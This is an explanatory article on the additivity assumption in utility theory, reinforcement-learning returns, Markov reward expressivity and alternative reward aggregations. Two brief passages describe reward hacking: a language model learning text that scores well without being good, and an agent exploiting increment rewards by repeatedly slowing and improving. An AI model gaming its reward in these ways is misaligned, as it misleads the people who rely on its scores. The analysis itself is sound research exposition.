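# The additivity assumption in reward sums, preference aggregation and impact measures

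## What it means for value to add up

A measure of value is additive, or additively separable, when the value of a whole equals the sum of separate values of its parts, so that no part's contribution depends on the others. The weight of a shopping bag is additive, but the pleasure of a meal mostly is not, because how much a sauce adds depends on the food it is served with. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) reports that economists of the 1890s usually valued a bundle of goods by adding up a utility for each good, although Irving Fisher had recognised by 1892 that such a sum can fail when goods complement or replace one another. Philosophers face the same problem with lives, which *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) introduces through the simplest view, that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its days. G. E. Moore warned in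 1903 against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts.

The question matters for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, because many alignment methods score a whole by adding scores for its parts. Some add up the rewards at each step of an agent's run, or the marks for each line of a chain of reasoning. Others add across goals, across people who disagree, or across the options that an action has closed off. Each sum is justified only if the value each part contributes does not depend on the other parts, and designers seldom state or test this condition. Fishburn, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), observed that most procedures then used to rate people and products also relied on additivity, often implicitly.

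### A test with four outcomes

A utility function gives each outcome a number such that preferences between gambles follow the expected number, that is, the average weighted by probability. Take a whole with two parts, each either present or absent. Its utility u is additive exactly when

u(both) + u(neither) = u(first only) + u(second only).

Rearranging the equation gives u(both) − u(second only) = u(first only) − u(neither), so the first part adds as much value when the second is present as when it is absent. With more parts or more levels, the equation has to hold for every pair of parts and every pair of levels of each, whatever the other parts are like.

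Suppose a cold room has two heaters. Comfort is 0 with neither running, 10 with either one alone and 13 with both. Comfort is not additive over heaters, because the values for each heater alone sum to 20, not 13. The first heater adds 10 and the second adds only 3. This is a case of diminishing returns, in which each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before.

Choices between sure outcomes don't reveal whether the heaters' values add up. The owner of the room ranks both heaters above one and one above none, and a score of one point per heater gives the same ranking. The difference appears with gambles. The owner values an even chance of both heaters or neither at 6.5 and one heater for certain at 10, while a sum would make the two equal.

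The link between sums and gambles is general. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) derives in a few lines that u(A) − u(B) equals u(C) − u(D) exactly when an even gamble between A and D is as good as an even gamble between B and C. We can therefore test whether a person's comfort is additive without mentioning numbers, by offering two arrangements in which a coin flip decides which heaters run. In the first, heads turns on both heaters and tails turns on neither. In the second, heads turns on one heater and tails turns on the other. Each heater has an even chance of running in both arrangements, so a person with additive comfort is indifferent between them. The owner of this room has a strong preference.

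Parts can also be worth more together than apart. In *Graphical models for preference and utility*, Bacchus and Grove (2013) give an agent a utility of 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither. Having both is therefore worth 5, while the separate values add up to only 3. If all four combinations are equally likely, expected utility is 2. If the agent instead has an even chance of getting both or neither, expected utility is 2.5, although the probability of health and the probability of wealth are still one half each. Under Bacchus and Grove's definition of additive independence, the agent cares only about the probabilities for each part taken singly, so correlation between parts doesn't matter.

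When the parts vary continuously, the gap between the two sides of the test becomes the cross-derivative of u, the rate at which the marginal value of one good changes as the amount of the other increases. Eeckhoudt, Pagani and Peluso explain that a person with a negative cross-derivative prefers gambles in which a shortage of one good comes with more of the other. The cross-derivative is negative for the heaters and positive for health and wealth.

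### Three meanings of "linear"

The comfort figures mean something definite because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, set out its four axioms for preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: any two gambles are comparable, and indifference counts as a comparison.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
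- Continuity: when M lies between L and N in preference, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: a preference between L and M survives when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function represents them by its expected value. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof also shows how to measure an outcome's utility, by fixing the numbers for the worst and best outcomes and then finding the gamble between those two that is exactly as good as the outcome in question. The owner of the cold room is indifferent between one heater for certain and a 77 per cent (10/13) chance of both heaters, with nothing otherwise. If the owner had named 50 per cent, comfort would have been additive. Changing the zero or unit affects both sides of the four-outcome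 test in the same way, so the result stays the same.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a utility function of this sort "linear", a word that can be used for three separate claims, which are easily confused. The first is that utility is averaged over probabilities, so a half chance of an outcome contributes half its utility. The second is that the utility of a whole is the sum of the utilities of its parts. The third is that utility is proportional to quantity, so twice the amount is worth twice as much. Expected utility theory commits a person only to the first. When Daniel Bernoulli proposed maximising expected utility in 1738, he used a utility of money with diminishing returns, so the theory did not assume proportionality even at the start.

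Additivity and proportionality do not imply each other. A person whose utility is the logarithm of income plus the logarithm of free time has an additive utility that is proportional to neither. The area of a plot of land is proportional to its length at any given width, and to its width at any given length, but it is a product and fails the four-outcome test. The two properties coincide in one case, when the parts are interchangeable units, each worth the same alone, such as the heaters or copies of the same answer. A sum over such units is proportional to their number, so diminishing returns in the number are a failure of additivity.

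Averaging over chance is also much easier to defend than adding over parts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out that the alternatives in a gamble are mutually exclusive, so they cannot complement each other. The parts of a whole occur together and can complement each other, as in Fishburn and Wakker's example of a left shoe, which is worth more to someone who has the right one. Even so, the independence axiom has had critics since 1952, when Maurice Allais presented choices in which, by his account, most people violate it. They prefer a certain 100 million dollars to a 98 per cent chance of 500 million, but reverse this preference when both probabilities are divided by a hundred. Anyone who adds over parts faces this dispute too and makes a further assumption.

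### When a sum exists

Gérard Debreu proved the central result for outcomes without risk in 1960. Suppose wholes have at least three parts that matter, and preferences over them are complete, transitive and continuous. If the preference between two wholes that share some parts never depends on what those shared parts are, then some sum, with one function for each part, reproduces the ranking. For example, take two holidays that differ in destination and length but share a hotel. Someone who prefers the first must still prefer it when both move to the same worse hotel. Any ranking given by a sum meets this condition because the shared terms cancel, but the converse is hard to prove. With only two parts, the condition is too weak because it requires only a fixed order from worse to better within each part, so a further condition on trade-offs is needed.

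Debreu's sum need not be the utility that represents preferences over gambles, as the heaters showed. Fishburn's 1965 theorem shows that this utility, the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, is itself a sum if a person is indifferent between certain pairs of gambles, built so that each part of the outcome has the same probabilities in both. The proof does not assume continuity or restrict what the parts can be.

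In their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out conditions under which utility is either a sum or a particular kind of product. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) summarises the theory. A pair of attributes is preferentially independent when the trade-off between them does not depend on the levels of the other attributes. An attribute is utility independent when preferences among gambles in which only it varies do not depend on the levels of the others. With three or more attributes, utility takes one of the two forms if one attribute is utility independent and every pair containing it is preferentially independent. With two attributes, it is enough that each is utility independent of the other.

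A simple calculation distinguishes additive from multiplicative utility. If utility runs from 0, with every attribute at its worst, to 1, with every attribute at its best, each attribute's constant is the utility of having it at its best and all the others at their worst. Utility is additive exactly when these constants total 1. A total above 1 means the attributes can replace one another, as with the heaters (20/13, or about 1.54), and a total below 1 means they need one another, as with Bacchus and Grove's agent (0.6).

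Keeney holds that an analyst should check the assumptions with the person whose preferences are at stake. In a small piece of doctoral work, Keeney did this with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before fitting any utility function, Keeney confirmed utility independence between two attributes, running short of blood and letting it expire.

None of these theorems determines which parts to use. Applied to whole trajectories, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give each trajectory a utility, but they don't make that utility a sum over the trajectory's moments. Bowling and colleagues need a further axiom about time to get that sum. Summing over people also requires further assumptions, such as those in John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem.

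### Parts and scales

Whether value is additive depends on how its parts are described. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz (2022) likes cycling and likes music but dislikes combining them, because he also values concentration and can't concentrate on either when he does both. The sum fails if it counts only cycling and music, but works once concentration counts as a part. Schwarz concludes that additivity constrains how to describe values, so where it seems to fail, the list of things that ultimately matter is incomplete. Such a redescription is always possible, because as a last resort one can treat the whole as a single part, and a sum with one term is trivially correct.

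This defence is of little use to someone who has already fixed the parts. An engineer who adds scores over steps, or over answers, has chosen a description, and additivity may be false under that description. Changing the description to restore additivity has drawbacks. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot that must not let mail sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. If the robot's state records only where the robot is and whether there is mail, no score attached to that state can express the requirement. Adding the length of time the mail has waited restores the sum, but it creates many more states to plan over and makes each action clumsier to describe.

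Additivity also depends on the scale. Discomfort in the cold room can be defined as 100 minus seven times comfort, which gives 100 with no heater, 30 with one and 9 with both. Each heater cuts discomfort to 30 per cent of what it was, so the effects multiply. Logarithms turn products into sums. In base 10 the logarithms of the three figures are 2, 1.48 and 0.95, and each heater takes off 0.52, so the heaters are perfectly additive in log discomfort. But the average of log discomfort no longer tracks the owner's choices. It is 1.48 both for the gamble on both heaters or neither and for one heater for certain, and the owner is far from indifferent between these. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility still represents the same choices after a change of zero or unit, but taking a logarithm is a different kind of change. Anyone who reports that value is additive on some scale therefore still has to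 show that averaging over chance is valid on that scale.

### Rewards, returns and learned scores

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring what it does. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action, and a trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run. The reward r is the score given at one step. The return is the score of the whole trajectory, usually the discounted sum of rewards,

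r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Boutilier and colleagues give their robot 10 points in every situation where no mail is waiting to be collected or delivered. In one run of six situations, mail arrives after the first and reaches the user's office by the sixth, so the robot earns 10 points in the first and 10 in the sixth, for a total of 20. With γ at 0.9, the last 10 points count for 5.9, and the discounted total, or return, is 15.9.

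Nobody can write down a reward for a helpful answer or a fair summary as one can for delivered mail. Developers of language models therefore train a reward model, a network that learns to score text from the judgements of annotators, who may be people or models standing in for them. Annotators usually say which of two answers is better, so developers need a formula that connects choices with scores. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

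P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an option's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

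Reinforcement learning from human feedback puts these pieces together. The language model is the policy. The prompt is its starting situation, and each token it writes, a word or a fragment of one, is an action. The model first produces pairs of answers to many prompts, annotators choose between them, and developers fit a reward model to the choices. Further training then changes the language model so as to raise

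expected score − β × drift from the original model.

Drift is the average, over the answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the original. The constant β sets how heavily drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from answers typical of the original model, and its scores become unreliable for answers that are very different. Without the penalty, the new model learns to write text that scores well without being good, which is called reward hacking. The penalty makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

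Drift is a sum over tokens that requires no assumption about value. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Each term still depends on the earlier tokens, so the same word can add a lot to drift in one sentence and almost nothing in another.

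## The discounted sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the steps of a run, and researchers commonly assume that such totals can describe any goal. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) began the systematic study of which goals such a reward can express.

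The answer depends on what information can affect the number. The standard choice is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. A step is a transition in which the agent is in some state, takes an action and arrives in a next state. The designer decides what a state records, which determines how much of the earlier history can affect the reward.

### A medicine that needs two doses

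Suppose a medicine cures a patient only if the patient takes both the morning and the evening dose. The utility of a day is 1 with both doses and 0 otherwise. Let the morning dose earn a reward of a and the evening dose a reward of b. A day with only one dose is worth 0, so a and b must both be 0, and a day with both doses then scores 0 instead of 1. Discounting the evening reward doesn't help, since γb is also 0. Rewards for skipping a dose don't help either, because the four-outcome test fails: the utilities of taking both doses and taking neither add up to 1, while the utilities of taking only the morning dose and only the evening dose add up to 0.

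Rewarding the best behaviour is still easy. If each dose has a reward of ½, the total is highest when the patient takes both. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the reward hypothesis holds trivially when the goal is to take one prescribed action in each state, because a designer can give a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other.

But rewards of ½ misvalue everything except the best and worst days. A plan that always delivers exactly one dose scores the same as a plan with an even chance of both or neither, although the first plan never cures anyone. If each dose also has side effects that reduce the day's value by 0.2, a patient who has missed the morning dose should skip the evening one, which can no longer do any good. An agent that maximises the sum would administer it anyway, for an apparent gain of 0.3.

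### From single trajectories to a sum

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone allow any ranking of whole trajectories, so an agent might have to consider its entire past before each action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add axioms that restrict which rankings are allowed.

Memorylessness is the weakest of them. Let L and M be two gambles over what happens from some state onwards. Under memorylessness, the preference between L and M is the same whatever trajectory led to that state. This has a strong consequence. Fix a transition t. The utility of "t, then L" and the utility of L alone now rank all the gambles L in the same way, and a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique apart from its zero and unit. The two utilities can therefore differ only by a shift and a positive scale:

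u(t, then the rest) = r(t) + m(t) · u(the rest).

We need only two numbers for every transition, a reward r and a multiplier m, instead of one number for every trajectory. Writing out the recursion gives r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃ + …. If these totals converge, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

What a step adds to the total can still depend on earlier steps, so this is not yet a sum of separate values. Suppose a blister on the first day of a hike halves the hiker's pleasure on every later day but doesn't change which routes are better than which. The hiker's preferences are memoryless, with a multiplier of ½ on the transition that causes the blister, but what the third day adds depends on what happened on the first. If every transition has the same multiplier, that multiplier is the discount factor. A day's contribution then depends only on its own events and its date, so value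 is again additive over dated steps.

The medicine example violates even memorylessness, because taking the evening dose is better than skipping it if the patient took the morning dose, but the two are equally good if the patient missed the morning dose.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity axiom is stronger. It concerns a choice between two gambles with the same odds:

- with probability p, trajectory τ₁ and then L; otherwise N
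- with probability p, trajectory τ₁ and then M; otherwise K

The preference must stay the same when another trajectory τ₂, ending in the same state, replaces τ₁ in both. Because N and K can differ, the difference between them can offset the difference between L and M, so the axiom fixes how much better L is than M as well as which is better. The hiker violates the axiom because a blister halves how much better one route is than the other, so a difference between N and K that was too small to change the choice before the blister may change it afterwards.

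Additivity forces every multiplier to be 1, and the proof is short. Count stopping at once as worth 0, and let τ be a continuation of t whose utility is not 0. A fair coin toss with τ on heads and stopping on tails is as good as one with stopping on heads and τ on tails. Now insert t before whatever follows heads in both gambles. By additivity the indifference survives, so

½(r + m · u(τ)) + ½ · 0 = ½ · r + ½ · u(τ).

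Hence m · u(τ) = u(τ), so m = 1. If nothing of value can follow t, the multiplier makes no difference, and we can set it to 1.

This leaves a plain sum with no discounting. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reintroduce discounting by changing the environment so that each step has a chance of ending the run. If γ is 0.9, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each step, like a robot that may break down, so it reaches the fourth reward with probability 0.9³. This is a good reason to discount when runs really do end that way. If a designer discounts for another reason, their preferences violate the additivity axiom and they need a weaker axiom.

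### Which history to delay

Bowling and colleagues supply such an axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It gives each transition t a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and requires that putting t in front of any two histories A and B shrinks the difference between their utilities by that factor:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

The formal version uses only gambles and requires two of them to be equally good. The first gives "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The second gives "t, then B" with the same probability and A otherwise.

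If a person does not discount, γ(t) is 1 and the coin is fair. Let t be a day's wait at an airport, A a fortnight by the sea and B a fortnight of house repairs. In the first arrangement, heads brings the wait and then the sea, while tails brings the repairs at once. In the second, heads brings the wait and then the repairs, while tails brings the sea at once. Both give even chances of the sea and of the wait, and they differ only in which fortnight the wait delays. A person who does not discount must be indifferent between them, however much better the sea is. An impatient person would choose the second arrangement, and so would someone whom the wait would leave too tired to enjoy the beach. If γ(t) is 0.9, the probability of heads must be about 53 per cent for the person to be indifferent, because the higher probability compensates for the discount on what follows the wait.

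Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a transition-dependent discount γ such that u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h). They have formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. Their algorithm recovers the rewards and discounts from a person's comparisons. It finds a transition's discount from how much value a second occurrence adds. If a transition is worth 10 when it happens once and 19 when it happens twice in a row, the second occurrence added 9, so the discount is 0.9.

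Given the other four axioms, temporal indifference with γ(t) equal to 1 everywhere is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity. Memorylessness corresponds to allowing any positive multiplier, including one above 1. Discounts from 0 to 1 cover the commonly used objectives, including those for finite tasks, where the discount falls to 0 at the end.

A discount of 0 can even represent the medicine example. Suppose skipping the morning dose has a discount of 0, taking it has a discount of 1, and the evening dose earns a reward of 1. Every full day then has the right utility, because skipping the morning dose in effect ends the day and cancels any reward from the evening. However, a history consisting of the evening dose alone now counts as a success. The method also fails for a drug that cures in one dose and poisons in two. Taking the evening dose is then better only if the morning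 dose was skipped, and only a negative multiplier could produce that reversal.

### Stationarity and the constant discount factor

Economists had studied the same problem for streams of consumption. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes. The best known postulate is stationarity. If two programmes begin with the same consumption, dropping that first period and moving everything else one period earlier leaves the preference between them unchanged. Stationarity is close to memorylessness, but it applies to outcomes without risk. Epstein (1983) extended stationarity to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility four decades before the work on rewards.

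Stationarity does not by itself give a constant discount factor. It fixes which continuation is better, but how much a better tomorrow matters could still depend on today's consumption, as it does for the hiker. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, isolate the other condition, initial-tradeoff independence: trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on consumption in later ones. They prove that the two conditions, together with completeness, transitivity and some technical requirements, hold exactly when

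u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

represents the preferences, with a single discount factor ρ between 0 and 1. The reason it is constant is roughly this. Once value is a sum over periods, delaying everything by one period must preserve every comparison, which it can do only by shrinking all differences in the same proportion. A second delay shrinks them in that proportion again. Bleichrodt and colleagues also repair Koopmans's own analysis, which never specified the set of programmes and implied, unintentionally, that utility is bounded.

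Koopmans's original list of postulates includes non-complementarity, which HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* writes out. It requires that the ranking of two options for today not depend on what comes later. Preferences over the two doses violate it, because the morning dose is worth taking only if the evening dose follows.

The usual argument for a constant discount factor is that it keeps people from reversing their plans as time passes. Bowling and colleagues describe a person who prefers 110 dollars in 101 days to 100 dollars in 100 days, but takes the 100 dollars when the hundredth day arrives. Many people choose this way. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical condition empirically, and its violations led economists to hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount between neighbouring periods weakens as both move further away.

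Avoiding reversals does not require a constant discount factor. Bowling and colleagues observe that the independence axiom already makes plans consistent, meaning that the better continuation of a possible history is still better if that history occurs. Their theorem allows a different discount for every transition, so a constant factor needs the further premise that no event changes how much the future counts. Boutilier and colleagues give two other reasons for discounting: earlier earnings can be invested, and discounting keeps an infinite total finite. With γ at 0.9 and at most 10 points a step, the total can't exceed 100. The second reason is mathematical convenience and has no bearing on what the designer wants. Even where each person has good reason for a constant factor, people may disagree about its size, which creates a separate problem when adding up their values.

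### Remembering the morning

Enlarging the state, which worked for the office robot's waiting mail, also works for the medicine example. The evening state can record whether the patient took the morning dose. The reward is then 1 for an evening dose that follows a morning dose, and 0 for everything else. The sum is now right for all four combinations of taking or missing each dose. Memorylessness also holds, because an evening after a dose and an evening after a missed dose are now different states. If side effects reduce the reward by 0.2 per dose, the agent correctly skips the evening dose after a missed morning dose.

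If designers may always do this, however, the reward hypothesis can't fail. Bowling and colleagues point out that any utility over histories yields a reward straight away. Let the reward for a transition t after history h be the increment u(h, then t) − u(h). Over a run in which the history grows from h₀, with nothing in it, to hₙ, the rewards add up to

[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀).

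All the intermediate terms cancel. The construction works for doses that are effective only together, for doses that are poisonous together, and for a goal that depends only on the best or worst moment of a run. For the medicine, it produces the repaired rewards, which are 1 for an evening dose that follows a morning dose and 0 for everything else. So the claim that value is a sum of rewards rules nothing out unless we limit what a reward may depend on. The history plays the same role here as the list of things that matter does in Schwarz's redescription of cycling and music.

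The claim has content when memory is limited, and goals differ in how much memory they need. Some goals need no memory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider agents for whom only the final result counts, as in chess or tennis but not in gymnastics or diving. Each state then has a number φ, and the utility of a trajectory is φ at its end minus φ at its start. Each transition adds the change in φ, which depends only on that transition.

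Rewarding increments works only if losses count as well as gains. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a runner preparing for a marathon who aims each day to beat the previous day's time. If slower days carry no penalty, the runner does best by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. This is reward hacking, because an agent can collect points indefinitely without getting any faster.

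### What the memory costs

Remembering one yes-or-no fact doubles the number of evening states, but remembering the full history requires far more states. In a week with two doses a day, 8,192 records are possible by the time the last dose is due. An environment with ten possible transitions at each step has 10²⁰ histories after twenty steps. A learning agent will almost never meet the same history twice, so it can't learn the value of each from experience. Abel and colleagues therefore doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute such rewards at all.

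For most goals, the agent needs to remember much less. If the cure requires all fourteen doses, the agent only needs to remember whether the patient has missed one. If twelve are enough, it needs to remember how many the patient has missed, and can stop counting at three.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a general rule for saving memory in this way. Two histories can share one memory state if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every plan for the future, and remain equivalent after any common next step. Under Haskell's axioms, merging all such histories leaves the smallest memory that still lets one calculate values backwards from the end, one period at a time. In this calculation, a period's value can be a more general function than a sum of current consumption and the value of what follows, so a small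 memory does not require an additive utility. Applying the rule also requires knowing the preferences well enough to say which histories are equivalent.

The agent must also have access to the added fact. Bowling and colleagues let a designer compute rewards from observations that the agent lacks, so a nurse who saw the morning dose could assign the right reward in the evening. But an assistant that starts work at noon and never learns what happened that morning can't tell whether to give the second dose.

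Memory can make it possible to reward a behaviour without making the original objective additive. In one of Bowling and colleagues' examples, chance gives the agent 0 or 1, the agent then chooses 0 or 1, and the return is the sum of the two numbers. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its average return minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a return of 1, for a score of 1. An agent that doesn't remember the first number can't follow this better policy. Once the state includes that number, rewarding the opposite choice produces the right behaviour. The score is still not an expected sum of rewards, because variance is not an average of fixed values assigned to individual histories.

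### What no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues study which tasks rewards can express when the state description is fixed. In their setup, a designer must convey a task to a learning agent through rewards alone. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories. They prove that, for each form, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures.

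One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, when the state records only the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no reward makes these four policies optimal and no others. Any reward gives each state a set of best actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from those sets. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then so is going north on some squares and east on others. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

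A smaller example from Abel and colleagues has the same structure as the drug that poisons in two doses. The agent passes through two states with two actions in each, and must choose each action exactly once. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to a violation of temporal indifference. If the task instead rules out only the policy that picks the second action in both states, a reward can put the three acceptable policies above the fourth by giving the second action a lower reward, but it can't also make all three equally good. This matters only if the designer cares how the acceptable policies rank against each other.

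Alice can check before training whether a task is expressible. Abel and colleagues compute how often each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. A linear program then finds rewards under which the acceptable policies tie and the others score lower, or shows that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The problem becomes NP-hard if Alice may use only finitely many reward values. A task can also be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward working in both.

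Inexpressible tasks were common in their experiments. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and some of the sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting. The share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the failures are not confined to specially built examples. However, the shares do not estimate how often a designer would want a task that rewards cannot express, because random sets are not the tasks people actually want done.

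The usual repair works here too. If the state also records the direction of the first move, a reward for continuing in that direction is Markov, though the number of states roughly quadruples. The theorem therefore applies to goals under a given description of the state, and a designer can avoid it by using a richer description. A designer can also replace the single-number reward with one that has several components. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that such a reward can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues reply that anyone who uses this extra freedom violates at least one of their five axioms.

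### Objections to the axioms themselves

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, accept the theorem of Bowling and colleagues and use it against the reward hypothesis. Expressing a goal as a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms, and they find two of them doubtful. Completeness requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable, but some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are not, or that a walk on the beach and a breakfast have no common measure. Independence rules out attitudes to risk like those shown by Allais's choices. They want researchers to stay open to other ways of stating goals, such as constraints, logical formulas and measures of risk.

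Both objections are to expected utility, not to adding rewards over time. The medicine example raises a different problem, because per-dose rewards misrepresent the patient's preferences over days even though those preferences are complete and satisfy independence.

Abel and Ho recast the debate in terms from linguistics, treating rewards as the syntax of a goal (the symbols and the rules for combining them) and preferences over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, and two different reward functions can mean the same thing. On this view, the theorems of 2021 and 2023 are about what one language can express. Their informal version of the 2021 result is too strong, since they claim that every finite environment contains an inexpressible set of policies. The original theorem is only that some environments do. An environment with a single state does not, because Alice can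 pick out any set she likes with a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

Their comparison of goal languages helps explain why the discounted sum has lasted. They list average reward, risk-sensitive objectives, constraints and temporal logic as able to express more than a discounted sum of Markov rewards. But the discounted sum makes a policy's value simple to compute step by step, while the average reward is harder to compute. Abel and Ho suggest that the field arguably chose its rules for combining rewards to keep this computation easy.

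## Scoring a history by its best, worst or newest moments

An agent can compute a policy's value step by step without summing rewards. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the reward at each step unchanged but change the function that combines the rewards into a return. This suits goals that depend on a single moment. A chemist using an agent to search for drugs needs one excellent molecule, however poor the earlier ones were, and a route through a computer network is only as fast as its slowest link.

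Suppose three runs earn these rewards:

| Run | Rewards | Sum | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0, 0, 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 6, 5, 1 | 12 | 6 | 1 |

Run C has the highest sum, run B the highest maximum and run A the highest minimum. The mean ranks the runs in the same order as the sum because they are equally long.

Neither the maximum nor the minimum is additive, as the four-outcome test shows when each of two steps earns 0 or 1. For the maximum, the utilities of succeeding at both steps and at neither add up to 1, while the utilities of the two single successes add up to 2. A second success adds nothing, so returns diminish even faster than for the two heaters. For the minimum, the corresponding totals are 1 and 0. The medicine that needs two doses is an example, since the utility of a day is the minimum of two yes-or-no rewards.

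### From the last reward to the first

Tang and colleagues define a return by a starting value, an update rule and a final step. The starting value is the result for an empty list of rewards. The update rule combines each reward with the result for all the rewards after it, and the final step turns the last result into a score. For the maximum of run C, the calculation starts at −∞ and works backwards through the rewards 1, 5 and 6, giving running maximums of 1, 5 and 6. The mean needs a count and a total, which start at (0, 0) and become (1, 1), (2, 6) and (3, 12). The final step divides 12 by 3 to get 4.

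With r for the reward and x for the result so far, the four returns are:

| Return | Starting value | Update rule | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 0 | r + γx | none |
| Discounted maximum | −∞ | max(r, γx) | none |
| Discounted minimum | ∞ | min(r, γx) | none |
| Mean | count n = 0, total t = 0 | n + 1, t + r | t / n |

A rule for calculating values follows directly. Fix a policy, leave chance aside for now, and let x(s) be the result for all the rewards from state s onwards. If s′ is the state after s, then x(s) is the update rule applied to r and x(s′):

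- sum: x(s) = r + γ · x(s′)
- maximum: x(s) = max(r, γ · x(s′))
- minimum: x(s) = min(r, γ · x(s′))
- mean: n(s) = n(s′) + 1 and t(s) = t(s′) + r, with value t(s) / n(s)

At the end of a run, x is the starting value. A Bellman equation gives the value at one step in terms of the value at the next, so an agent can store one result for each state instead of one for each history. The method covers any return that a fixed number of running figures can track, including the variance and the range. Tang and colleagues list its exclusion of the median as a limitation.

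A learning agent begins with guesses for x and repeatedly replaces each guess with the right-hand side of the equation. Tang and colleagues prove that the equation has only one solution if each update shrinks the gap between any two guesses by at least a fixed proportion. The discounted maximum meets this condition, but the undiscounted one doesn't. If an agent circles forever through states with a reward of 0, the undiscounted equation becomes x = max(0, x). Every non-negative x satisfies it, so the agent would never correct an initial guess of 50.

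Discounting also changes what a maximum or minimum measures. When γ is 0.8, the 8 at the end of run B counts for 5.12, and C has the higher discounted maximum. Run A earns 3 at every step, but its discounted minimum is 2.43 when γ is 0.9, and that minimum would keep falling if the run went on.

### Choosing the best continuation

The equations above evaluate a given policy. Finding the best policy by working backward in the same way also requires Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness, which means that earlier rewards never change which continuation is better. The sum satisfies this condition. When outcomes are deterministic, the maximum and the minimum nearly satisfy it, because an earlier reward can make two continuations tie but can't reverse their order. For example, if the history is scored by its maximum and has already included a reward of 6, continuations with maximums of 5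 and 3 are equally good.

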